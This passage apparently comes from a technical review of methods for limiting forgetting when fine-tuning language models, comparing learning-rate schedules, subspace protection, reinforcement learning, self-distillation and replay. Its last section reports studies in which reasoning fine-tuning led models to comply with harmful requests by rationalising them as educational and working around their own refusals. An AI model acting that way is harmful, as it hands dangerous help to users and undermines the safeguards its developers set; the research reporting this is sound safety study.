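| SFT | 83.5%, −9.6 | 83.3%, −9.0 |
| SFT at a small rate | 65.8%, −1.5 | 69.5%, −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5%, −2.5 | 63.3%, −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3%, −7.4 | 82.0%, −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3%, +0.1 | 84.3%, −1.2 |

The small learning rate and TALR each lost about half or more of the gain. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) takes the most extreme approach, leaving the hardest tokens out of the loss. In this comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct finished at 53.8% with that method, almost exactly where it started. The model can't learn an invented author's birthplace this way, because the birthplace is a hard token and the model never trains on it.

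FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, keeps every token at full weight and changes the learning rate during training:

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L} + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

$\bar{L}$ is a running average of the training loss, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A loss of 4 halves the base rate and a loss of 0.25 doubles it, up to the maximum. The model therefore takes small steps while the material is unfamiliar and larger ones as the loss falls. The formula comes from a proof that the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss.

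Across two models and three tasks, FINCH reduced the total loss of earlier ability by 93%. The comparison somewhat favours FINCH, because Prashant and colleagues selected each baseline's checkpoint by its score on the new task, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. A learning rate between those in the two SFT rows might have done better than either.

It is also unclear how much FINCH would help with long reasoning. Most tokens in a long trace are routine, so the average loss can be low even when the few tokens that introduce the new pattern are very unlikely. FINCH would then allow large steps from the start.

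### Why large steps do more damage

A higher learning rate can cause more forgetting even when the model learns the new data equally well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared runs that had reached the same training loss. In four models with 1 billion parameters, higher rates left the models worse at six general tasks, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original ones.

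Rofin and colleagues explain this by examining a single step. As the step gets longer, the representations keep rotating at about the same rate, but the training loss falls more and more slowly. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 unit, while a step twice as long lowers it by 0.16 and rotates them by 2 units. Lowering the loss by 0.80 then takes eight short steps, which rotate the representations by 8 units, or five long steps, which rotate them by 10. In their measurements, most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training.

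The starting model matters too. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in the model's loss on its original training data as

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert^2\, \kappa$$

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights and *κ* is the sharpness, meaning how steeply the original loss curves upwards in that direction. Moving twice as far causes four times the forgetting, and so does a fourfold increase in sharpness. The approximation holds only for small changes to the weights. Even so, it offers a reason why weight drift gave Joshi and colleagues no warning: drift measures the distance but not the sharpness.

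Watts and colleagues tested whether flatter models forget less by continuing the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B with a method that keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model forgot 31% less than one trained with the standard recipe. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, using a higher learning rate during pretraining or shortening its final decay also reduced later forgetting.

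A high learning rate in pretraining tends to leave the model in a flatter region of the loss, where later weight changes do less harm, while a high rate in fine-tuning does more harm. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the rate towards the end of pretraining makes the model sharper, meaning that its loss rises faster when its weights change, and that this helps explain why some models forget more during fine-tuning if they were pretrained for longer. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can't change its sharpness so easily, but should search for a suitable fine-tuning rate again when switching to a new base model.

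### Protecting the main directions of the weights

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, limit the directions in which the weights can move. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition describes it as a set of paired input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Subspace tuning freezes the strongest pairs. If the columns of *V* and *U* are the protected input and output directions, and $\Delta W$ is the change that the optimiser proposes, the model receives only

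$$A\,\Delta W\,B, \qquad \text{where } A = I - UU^\top \text{ and } B = I - VV^\top$$

Multiplying by *B* removes any change in how the matrix responds to protected inputs, and multiplying by *A* removes any change along protected outputs. Chavan and colleagues usually protect 99% of the directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 input and 41 output directions free to change, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 adjustable numbers, compared with 65,536 for a rank-8 LoRA.

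The filter that removes changes in protected directions has to come after the optimiser, because Adam rescales each number in the gradient separately and can turn a filtered gradient into a step that changes those directions. In a small test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 69% of the weight change was in protected directions when the researchers filtered the gradient, and none was when they filtered the final step. Recalculating the protected directions during training gives the model more room to learn, but ties the protection less closely to the original weights.

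The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on long reasoning traces in four subjects. Each cell gives accuracy in the new subject and average accuracy on five earlier tests. The average on the earlier tests was 81.0% before training. "Refreshed" means refreshed every ten steps.

| Subject | Before | SFT | SFT, protected | SFT, refreshed | Self-distillation | Self-distillation, refreshed |
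|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2% | 77.6%, 55.5% | 80.1%, 80.0% | 84.0%, 80.2% | 88.1%, 57.0% | 85.8%, 80.0% |
| Finance | 70.5% | 72.3%, 23.7% | 73.0%, 82.3% | 75.3%, 75.7% | 67.9%, 56.0% | 74.1%, 77.3% |
| Pathology | 78.3% | 80.4%, 34.7% | 77.3%, 77.2% | 82.1%, 72.3% | 84.9%, 62.0% | 83.2%, 79.4% |
| Medicine | 74.8% | 72.9%, 36.3% | 72.4%, 78.9% | 76.6%, 71.2% | 79.6%, 66.3% | 77.5%, 79.0% |

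Protection prevented most of the forgetting, but without refreshing it, the model ended slightly worse at pathology and medicine than it began. Refreshing the protection produced gains in every subject but reduced earlier ability by 5 to 10 points in three of them. Self-distillation with refreshed protection gave the best balance, with gains in every subject and losses of at most 4 points.

Some of the forgetting under plain SFT looks like suppression of knowledge the model still has. After training on medicine, the model's coding score fell from 91.5% to 0%. Chavan and colleagues note that tuned models often stopped writing compilable code or following the requested format. A model that had lost all knowledge of programming would also score 0%, but such a complete loss seems unlikely after training on about 9,000 medical examples.

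Chavan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for all the main runs and did not tune it for each method, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues found that this rate can cause severe forgetting. When Chavan and colleagues tried three rates on the finance data, plain SFT reached its best accuracy in the new subject at the lowest rate, 0.00001, and beat both versions of subspace tuning at that rate. Subspace tuning was much less sensitive to the rate, which is useful to a developer who can't run a search for the best rate.

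The benefit also depends on the model and data. After five passes through the science data, protection reduced the loss of earlier ability from 37.7 points to 0.9 in Qwen3-14B, but only from 30.4 to 8.0 in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, protection halved this loss after training on tool use and made no difference after training on chemistry.

A KL penalty did not have the same effect. On the finance data, average accuracy on the earlier tests was 23.6% without a penalty and ranged from 10.6% to 23.2% across three penalty strengths. Li and Debnath found a KL penalty useful when training on bare answers, so whether it helps seems to depend on the data and the implementation.

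### LoRA and forgetting

The results from Prashant and colleagues only partly support LoRA's reputation for learning less and forgetting less than full fine-tuning. LoRA learned the invented biographies almost as well as full SFT, and it reduced the average loss from forgetting by 23% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 41% in Llama-3-8B. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a test of common misconceptions fell further with LoRA (16.4 points) than with full SFT (13.9).

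Lin and colleagues' LoRA results are weak evidence about forgetting. At their very low learning rates, LoRA reached only 18% and 27% on the clinical calculations, compared with 53% and 56% for full SFT, so it had barely learned the task. Gemma3-4B's LoRA score for earlier abilities was also the same at both rates (12.41%) and far below its scores with most other methods, which suggests a fault in the set-up or the scoring.

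OPLoRA is a LoRA variant that keeps its changes away from the main directions of the weights. In Chavan and colleagues' comparison, OPLoRA with its published settings averaged 63.1% on the earlier tests across the four subjects, compared with 37.6% for full SFT and 79.6% for subspace tuning without refreshing. Protecting 99% of the directions closed much of the gap with subspace tuning.

Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA. Without a comparison that tunes both LoRA and full fine-tuning to learn the new pattern and keep the default behaviour, LoRA is best treated as a way to save memory that may also reduce forgetting somewhat.

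### Checking the pattern as well as the score

Almost all of these results measure accuracy, but a model can stay accurate while its way of reasoning changes. A low learning rate doesn't guarantee that the pattern survives. Twist and colleagues found that reasoning traces collapsed on chemistry at a third of the learning rate chosen using joint utility for full SFT on what appears to be the same set of questions.

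In one experiment, Chavan and colleagues measured the length of the reasoning after training Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Plain SFT shortened the model's responses sharply, while subspace tuning with refreshing kept them close to their original length. Self-distillation kept the responses long but made the model refer to a "reference solution" that wasn't in the prompt, and subspace tuning made this much less common. These results are encouraging, but length doesn't show whether the model finished its reasoning, and Twist and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B often didn't.

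A developer can add the missing check to the four-test search by measuring the default behaviour after each run, along with the average of the earlier abilities. The default measure is how often the model reasons at length on easy questions if it should stay brief, or its valid reasoning rate if it should keep reasoning. If either the average or the default measure passes its limit, the next run uses a lower learning rate. If the default still changes at the lowest learning rate that teaches the new task, the developer should change the training examples or the loss.

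## Training on text the model writes itself

The model can write the training examples itself. This on-policy text is already reasonably probable under the model, so learning from it should require smaller changes than learning from another author's text, and smaller changes should preserve more of the default behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, which uses on-policy text.

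### Reinforcement learning and the KL law

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and with GRPO, varying the learning rate and other settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of the model's existing abilities. With GRPO, the benchmark scores barely moved as the model improved on the new task, even though they used no KL penalty to keep it close to the original. The scores fell with SFT, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

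In the mathematics comparison, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers, so SFT taught the model a long reasoning pattern as well as mathematics, while GRPO could improve the score using the pattern the model already had. Some of the loss may therefore come from learning the new pattern, and a developer who wants that pattern can't avoid that part of the loss by choosing a method that doesn't teach it.

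A small calculation shows why GRPO might preserve a default. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with brief reasoning 45% of the time, correctly with long reasoning 5% of the time and wrongly otherwise. If training removes the wrong responses and leaves the rest in proportion, the model is always right and keeps its default, reasoning briefly 90% of the time. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is log(1/0.50), or 0.69. If training instead leaves only the correct long responses, the model is also always right but loses its default, and the divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0.

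*RL's Razor* proves that the first solution is closer to the original model than any other solution that is always right. It also proves that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such solution, under conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet.

From this comes the paper's "empirical forgetting law", which predicts forgetting from

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

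where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the tuned one and the average runs over prompts from the new task. Measuring it requires no data from older tasks.

The main test used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The researchers trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even label as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions were equally good. Across about 500 runs per method, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change explained 34–58%. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

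The researchers then worked out which labels would make the network always right with the smallest possible KL, and used them for SFT. The network trained on these "oracle" labels forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the examples are close enough to what the model already does.

### Why the original model's answers are not enough

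Nobody can list every correct response of a real language model, so a developer can't compute the oracle. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found in *Retaining by Doing* that SFT on correct responses sampled from the original model often works badly as a substitute.

In one study, researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. After training on general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost an average of 14.0 points on other tasks when it learned from the original model's correct answers, 11.9 points when it learned from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers, and 0.5 points when it was trained with GRPO.

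Regenerating the answers with the current model at the start of each pass worked much better. In tests with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, it matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting.

A likely reason is that a fixed set of answers is on-policy only at the first step. As the model changes, each further pass over the set raises the probability of the same few responses and lowers the probability of others that were just as good. Newly sampled answers reflect the model as it changes and cover questions it has only just learned to solve.

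The next table covers the larger models. Each cell gives the points gained on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks. REINFORCE is a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO.

| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | +17.8, −7.7 | +8.6, +0.1 | +7.5, +0.8 |
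| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | +5.7, −2.9 | +6.4, +0.6 | +11.9, +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

SFT does not always cause these losses. Joshi and colleagues avoided them with well-chosen settings when they trained the same Llama model on general knowledge.

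### One mode or two

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the direction of the KL divergence it reduces. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model. SFT reduces the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the model is unlikely to write something the ideal model would. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, which is large when the model writes something the ideal model wouldn't.

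A model can reduce the divergence in the reverse direction by concentrating on one kind of good response and abandoning the rest, so one might expect this direction to cause more forgetting. To test this, the researchers replaced the language model with bell curves on a line. The ideal distribution had a large "old" peak near −3 and a small "new" peak near 3.5, and they measured how much the learner overlapped with each peak on a scale from 0 to 1.

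With a single peak, the learner had to leave the old position to reach the new one. As expected, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 in the forward direction and 0.70 in the reverse direction by the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

The result changed when the learner started with two peaks, a large one near the old position and a small one at 0.5. Forward training moved probability out of the large peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse training moved the small peak toward the new target and left the large one mostly unchanged. When the new target was further away, reverse training also began to cause forgetting.

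By analogy, a model that occasionally reasons at length already has a second peak, which on-policy training can enlarge without disturbing brief reasoning much. A model that never reasons at length is closer to the one-peak case, where on-policy training has no advantage. The analogy is loose because two curves on a line have little of a language model's structure.

### Two disagreements about the cause

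Chen and colleagues also checked the KL law on their two smallest models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. This correlation is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because they pooled three tasks with very different KL values. SFT on Countdown produced divergences of roughly 800 to 1,250, while SFT on general knowledge produced divergences of only 3 to 48 but losses of similar size. With such differences between tasks, the overall correlation could be low even if KL and forgetting were perfectly related within each task.

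Comparisons within a task are stronger evidence against using KL to predict the loss. After training on general knowledge, the small Qwen model lost 14.0 points with the original model's answers, at a KL of 3.0, and 11.9 points with the larger model's answers, at a KL of 9.2. KL clearly separated GRPO from both kinds of SFT, but of these two SFT runs, the one with the lower KL had the larger loss.

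The law also relies on change measured on the new task, where a developer adding a reasoning pattern wants the model to change. If the aim is long reasoning on hard questions and brief reasoning elsewhere, it makes more sense to measure KL on ordinary prompts, using responses recorded from the model before training.

Researchers also disagree about what protects the model in reinforcement learning. Song Lai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the protection comes from weighting responses by their reward, including negative weights for wrong ones. Both research groups tested this and concluded that on-policy data matters more. In the chemistry experiment in *RL's Razor*, on-policy training without negative examples behaved like GRPO, while off-policy training with negative examples behaved like SFT.

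The REINFORCE results in the table support the same conclusion, because REINFORCE doesn't use GRPO's weighting. Models trained with REINFORCE sometimes learned much less, which makes forgetting easier to avoid, but on general knowledge their gains were within 3 points of SFT's, with no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

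On-policy data doesn't guarantee that a reasoning pattern survives, however, since GRPO made thinking leakage worse in the Qwen3 models.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score responses, and many developers have only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses such examples to guide training on the model's own text. Each step works as follows:

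1. The "student" sees only the question and writes a response.
2. The "teacher", a copy of the same model, sees the question, the example answer and an instruction to respond in its own way, "including the thinking process".
3. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's response and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
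5. The teacher's weights move 1–5% of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher slowly improves too.

If *c* is the example answer and *φ* the teacher's weights, the loss for a student response *y* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDFT}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

The theory calls for this direction, but the researchers got better results with the two distributions swapped.

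Suppose the student begins a tool-use response with "Let", and the student and teacher both give that word a probability of 0.8. If they also agree on the alternatives, the loss at that token is 0. Later the student has to choose between two tools and gives the right one a probability of 0.3, while the teacher, which has seen the example, gives it 0.9. The loss at that token, computed as KL(teacher ‖ student), is 0.79. Training therefore concentrates on the choice of tool and doesn't change the model's style, whereas SFT would also teach the example's layout and wording.

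The method depends on the example improving the teacher without making it very different from the original model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of tool-use problems without the example and 100% with it in context. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

In the table below, each cell gives accuracy on the new task and the average on six older benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training.

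| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 42.9% | 30.1% |
| SFT | 66.2%, 53.4% | 63.2%, 56.0% | 35.5%, 60.2% |
| SDFT | 70.2%, 64.5% | 70.6%, 65.4% | 40.2%, 65.4% |

SDFT performs best in every comparison, but the researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which tends to select SFT runs that forget a lot. Joshi and colleagues found that well-tuned SFT rivals self-distillation on two of three tasks. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between the two methods when a model learns only one task.

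SDFT is more clearly useful when a reasoning model is trained on answers that contain no reasoning. SFT on medical answers lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average response of 4,180 tokens. The researchers didn't report how many responses contained a complete reasoning trace, which matters for a model family that tends to leave its reasoning unfinished.

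The student can also copy phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text…" or "Following the example…". Leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss removed most of these phrases without lowering accuracy.

### Where self-distillation learns too little

SDFT works only if the model can make good use of an example in its prompt. On the chemistry task, SDFT scored below SFT with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but 4 points above it with the 7-billion model and 7 points above it with the 14-billion model.

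Results on unfamiliar facts conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried SDFT on recent news with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. None scored above 11% with SDFT, while SFT reached 36–48%.

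The information given to the teacher probably explains part of the difference. In the disaster experiment, the teacher's prompt included both the source article and the answer. Accuracy fell to 75% with the article alone, and lower still with the answer alone. In the news experiment, the prompt contained only the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the student's early responses were mostly wrong, so the teacher was evaluating text that already contained mistakes.

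Their alternative, gold-conditioned distillation, keeps the teacher's probabilities but applies them to the example answer instead of the student's response. Models trained this way learned the news about as well as those trained with SFT and usually kept slightly more of their earlier ability. The method generates no text during training, so it should take less compute than SDFT, but it is also off-policy.

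In the same study, SDFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on four new tasks from 48.0% to 41.4%. All the methods used the same learning rate for a given model, so a different rate might have avoided the drop.

### Replaying the model's own text

Replay mixes examples of earlier behaviour into new training. It normally requires old training data, which most developers don't have. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that a language model can generate a substitute. Before training, the developer freezes a copy of the model and samples text from it. The loss is then

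$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

where the first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the new examples, *λ* sets the strength of the protection and the second term measures how far the model's predictions on the sampled text have moved from the frozen copy's.

Unlike SDFT, this method leaves the new examples unchanged. A developer can use long reasoning written by a stronger model and still train directly for preserving the old behaviour.

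The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Sampling from a chat model is awkward because it has learned to write replies, not the questions, so they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text. It produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial or a retelling of Cinderella. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests.

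When the replay text came from another model's training data, a KL penalty still reduced forgetting, but ordinary next-token training on that text increased it. The KL penalty only keeps the model's predictions on the text close to what they were before, while next-token training makes the model imitate the text.

It also matters which text the KL penalty applies to. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the new examples, and at moderate strength it prevented much of the learning. A penalty on replay text conflicts less with the new task. This difference may explain some of the mixed results with KL penalties in other studies.

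This kind of replay preserves the behaviour that appears in the sampled text, so text that resembles web pages may preserve the model's knowledge but not how it answers users' questions. A developer who wants to preserve the model's default way of reasoning should probably sample the original model's responses to ordinary prompts and apply the penalty to those, though Marek and colleagues didn't test this.

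### The limit set by capacity

Replay can't prevent all forgetting if the model has no spare capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained networks with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish. A network pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, however strong the penalty.

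Earlier estimates put the capacity of such networks at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so the 6-million-parameter network could store at most about 3 megabytes. Larger networks forgot less, even at the same pretraining loss.

Some small released models were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so they may also have little spare capacity. A reasoning pattern probably needs much less capacity than a language, but nobody seems to have measured how much it needs. If a small model keeps forgetting despite replay and a low learning rate, a larger model from the same family is worth trying.

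Where there is room, replay also reduces the need for very low learning rates. With replay, the small networks could train at a high rate with little forgetting, which took far fewer steps. Most of these experiments used networks with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Llama test used one with a billion or more.

### When self-distillation removes reflection

Training a model on text it wrote can still damage its reasoning if it had unusual help when writing that text. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 difficult mathematics problems with different amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

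| What the model saw besides the question | Accuracy | Tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the full solution writes confidently and expresses little doubt. To test whether training on this style does harm, the researchers trained the model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either with no help or with the full solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on the aided ones. On the easier MATH500, training on the aided responses lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 65.5%.

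The same thing happened with on-policy self-distillation, a close relative of SDFT. Performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher's prompt included the full solution, while GRPO slightly improved performance. Removing the reasoning trace from the solution reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Qwen3-8B also got worse in thinking mode.

Shorter reasoning and lower accuracy could have a common cause, so the researchers also ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words that express doubt. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. Losing expressions of doubt therefore seems to cause part of the decline in accuracy.

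This conflicts with the good results on chemistry and tool use, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. The chemistry set contains only six types of question, so a model can learn a confident routine for each, whereas the mathematics set contains 14,000 distinct problems and the tests use unfamiliar kinds of problem. When they trained Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode on at most 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation learned quickly and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512 problems, it performed worse than GRPO. SDFT's main results come from chemistry, tool use and medicine, so they are weak evidence that it preserves reasoning on varied problems.

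A developer of a reasoning model should therefore give the teacher only the answer or a short explanation, instead of a full reasoning trace. The same caution applies when a model can see the answer while writing reasoning for its own training data, as in AWS's guided traces.

It is less clear whether to update the teacher during training. Shenfeld and colleagues got worse results when they froze it, but Kim and colleagues found that updating it slowly worsened the loss of reflection, because each more confident student produced a more confident teacher. Freezing the teacher seems safer for a model that reasons at length.

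### Self-distillation on newer models

Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a guide for the company's training service Tinker, warns that the method is likely to work poorly on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models that think at length, unless the developer regenerates the example answers for those models. The original examples suit Qwen2.5, which reasons briefly.

The guide nevertheless reports encouraging results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained with LoRA on examples converted to a thinking format. Across three learning rates, training on tool use with SFT lowered the model's science score by 9 to 17 points, while SDFT changed it by −1 to +7 points.

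In the guide's second experiment, SDFT's retention depended on the learning rate. After further training on science, SDFT kept 94–97% of the tool-use score at the two lower rates but only 52% at the highest. SFT kept all of it at the middle rate and 12% at the highest. These results only partly support the guide's description of SDFT's retention as robust across learning rates.

These figures don't show whether the model still reasoned as it had before. The recipe also limits training responses to 2,048 tokens by default. A model that writes 10,000 tokens on a hard problem would train only on the beginning of its reasoning, not on the answer. The developer can avoid this by raising the limit or choosing problems that need shorter responses.

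### Teaching a pattern the model never produces

On-policy training can reinforce only what the model writes. If 5% of its responses contain the new pattern, a group of 64 has a 96% chance of including it at least once. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 6%. When the pattern does appear, it must also receive a higher reward than the alternatives to be reinforced.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a task that a model at first always fails, but it does so slowly. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to reassemble pictures cut into nine pieces. Both began at 0%. GRPO raised them to 66% and 75% after 27,360 steps, while SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o reached 70% and 78% after 4,100 steps. The models could begin to learn under GRPO because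 the reward gave partial credit for each piece in the right place. A simple reward for correct answers gives no such credit to a model that has only begun to check its work.

The researchers then used correct responses from the GRPO run as examples for SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 81% in 3,000 steps. Its score for locating objects in pictures fell from 90.0% to 81.4%, compared with 52.5% after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. Training a second model this way takes little compute, not counting the GRPO run needed to produce the examples.

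SDFT doesn't solve the problem either. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty getting a model that doesn't reason to write out its reasoning. The teacher might give "Wait" a higher probability at the end of a brief solution, but the student gets no training on what should follow until it starts writing such passages itself. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that ordinary SDFT already trains the student to match the teacher completely, so weakening the teacher's influence would protect old behaviour but wouldn't help teach the new pattern.

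| Method | What it needs | Cost compared with SFT | Can it teach an absent pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on outside examples | Examples of the pattern | – | Yes |
| SFT on fresh responses each pass | Prompts and a way to check answers | One round of generation per pass | Unlikely |
| GRPO | Prompts and a reward | 4 to 64 responses per prompt in these studies | Rarely, and slowly |
| SDFT | Example answers and a model that learns well from its prompt | About 2.5 times the computing and 4 times the time | Difficult |
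| SFT with self-generated replay | Examples and a frozen copy of the model | Generating the replay text, plus about a quarter more text per step | Yes |

A developer whose model never reasons at length therefore needs some outside examples. A sensible order is to start with a short run of SFT at a low learning rate, mixing in the original model's brief answers to ordinary questions, and to switch to on-policy training once the model regularly reasons at length. Qwen3's developers followed a similar order, though not to preserve a brief default. If the model already reasons at length now and then, the developer can try on-policy training first.

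## Keeping refusals and other safety behaviour

Training on long reasoning can also displace a model's default of refusing harmful requests, even when no example concerns safety. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could make an aligned model less safe even when the developer had no harmful intent. Reasoning data usually looks harmless. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that a keyword search of 10,000 reasoning examples flagged only 146, nearly all of them science problems that mentioned the poison ricin.

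### The same questions with and without reasoning

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3-14B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers in thinking mode, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They made a second training set with the same problems and final solutions but without the thinking.

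The safety test consisted of 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model did everything the user asked. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Training | Full compliance | Responses with self-rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Thinking and solutions | 53.7% | 67.3% |

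With 300 requests, the rise from 20.0% to 23.3% could easily be chance, but the rise to 53.7% could not. The other two models showed the same contrast.

Self-rationalisation means that the model finds a reason to comply with a harmful request. The original model often refused briefly. After training on long reasoning, it would note the danger, decide that the request might have an educational purpose, and then give the harmful details with some warnings. Self-rationalisation was detected by counting phrases, so longer responses are more likely to be counted, and the last column is weaker evidence than the compliance figures.

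Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning trains a model to keep trying other approaches when it gets stuck, so it may treat its own refusal as an obstacle to work around. This is plausible, but the two training sets also differ in length, and the model trained on thinking can reason more before it answers a harmful request. Testing that model with an empty thinking block would help show whether the damage comes from the changed weights or from the thinking itself. The starting models also had no instruction tuning, so these results are only indirect evidence about a finished assistant.

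### Abilities that dip and recover

The same training improved reasoning well beyond mathematics, but only after a sharp drop. The table gives Qwen3-14B-Base's average accuracy over three training runs.

| Test | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
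| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
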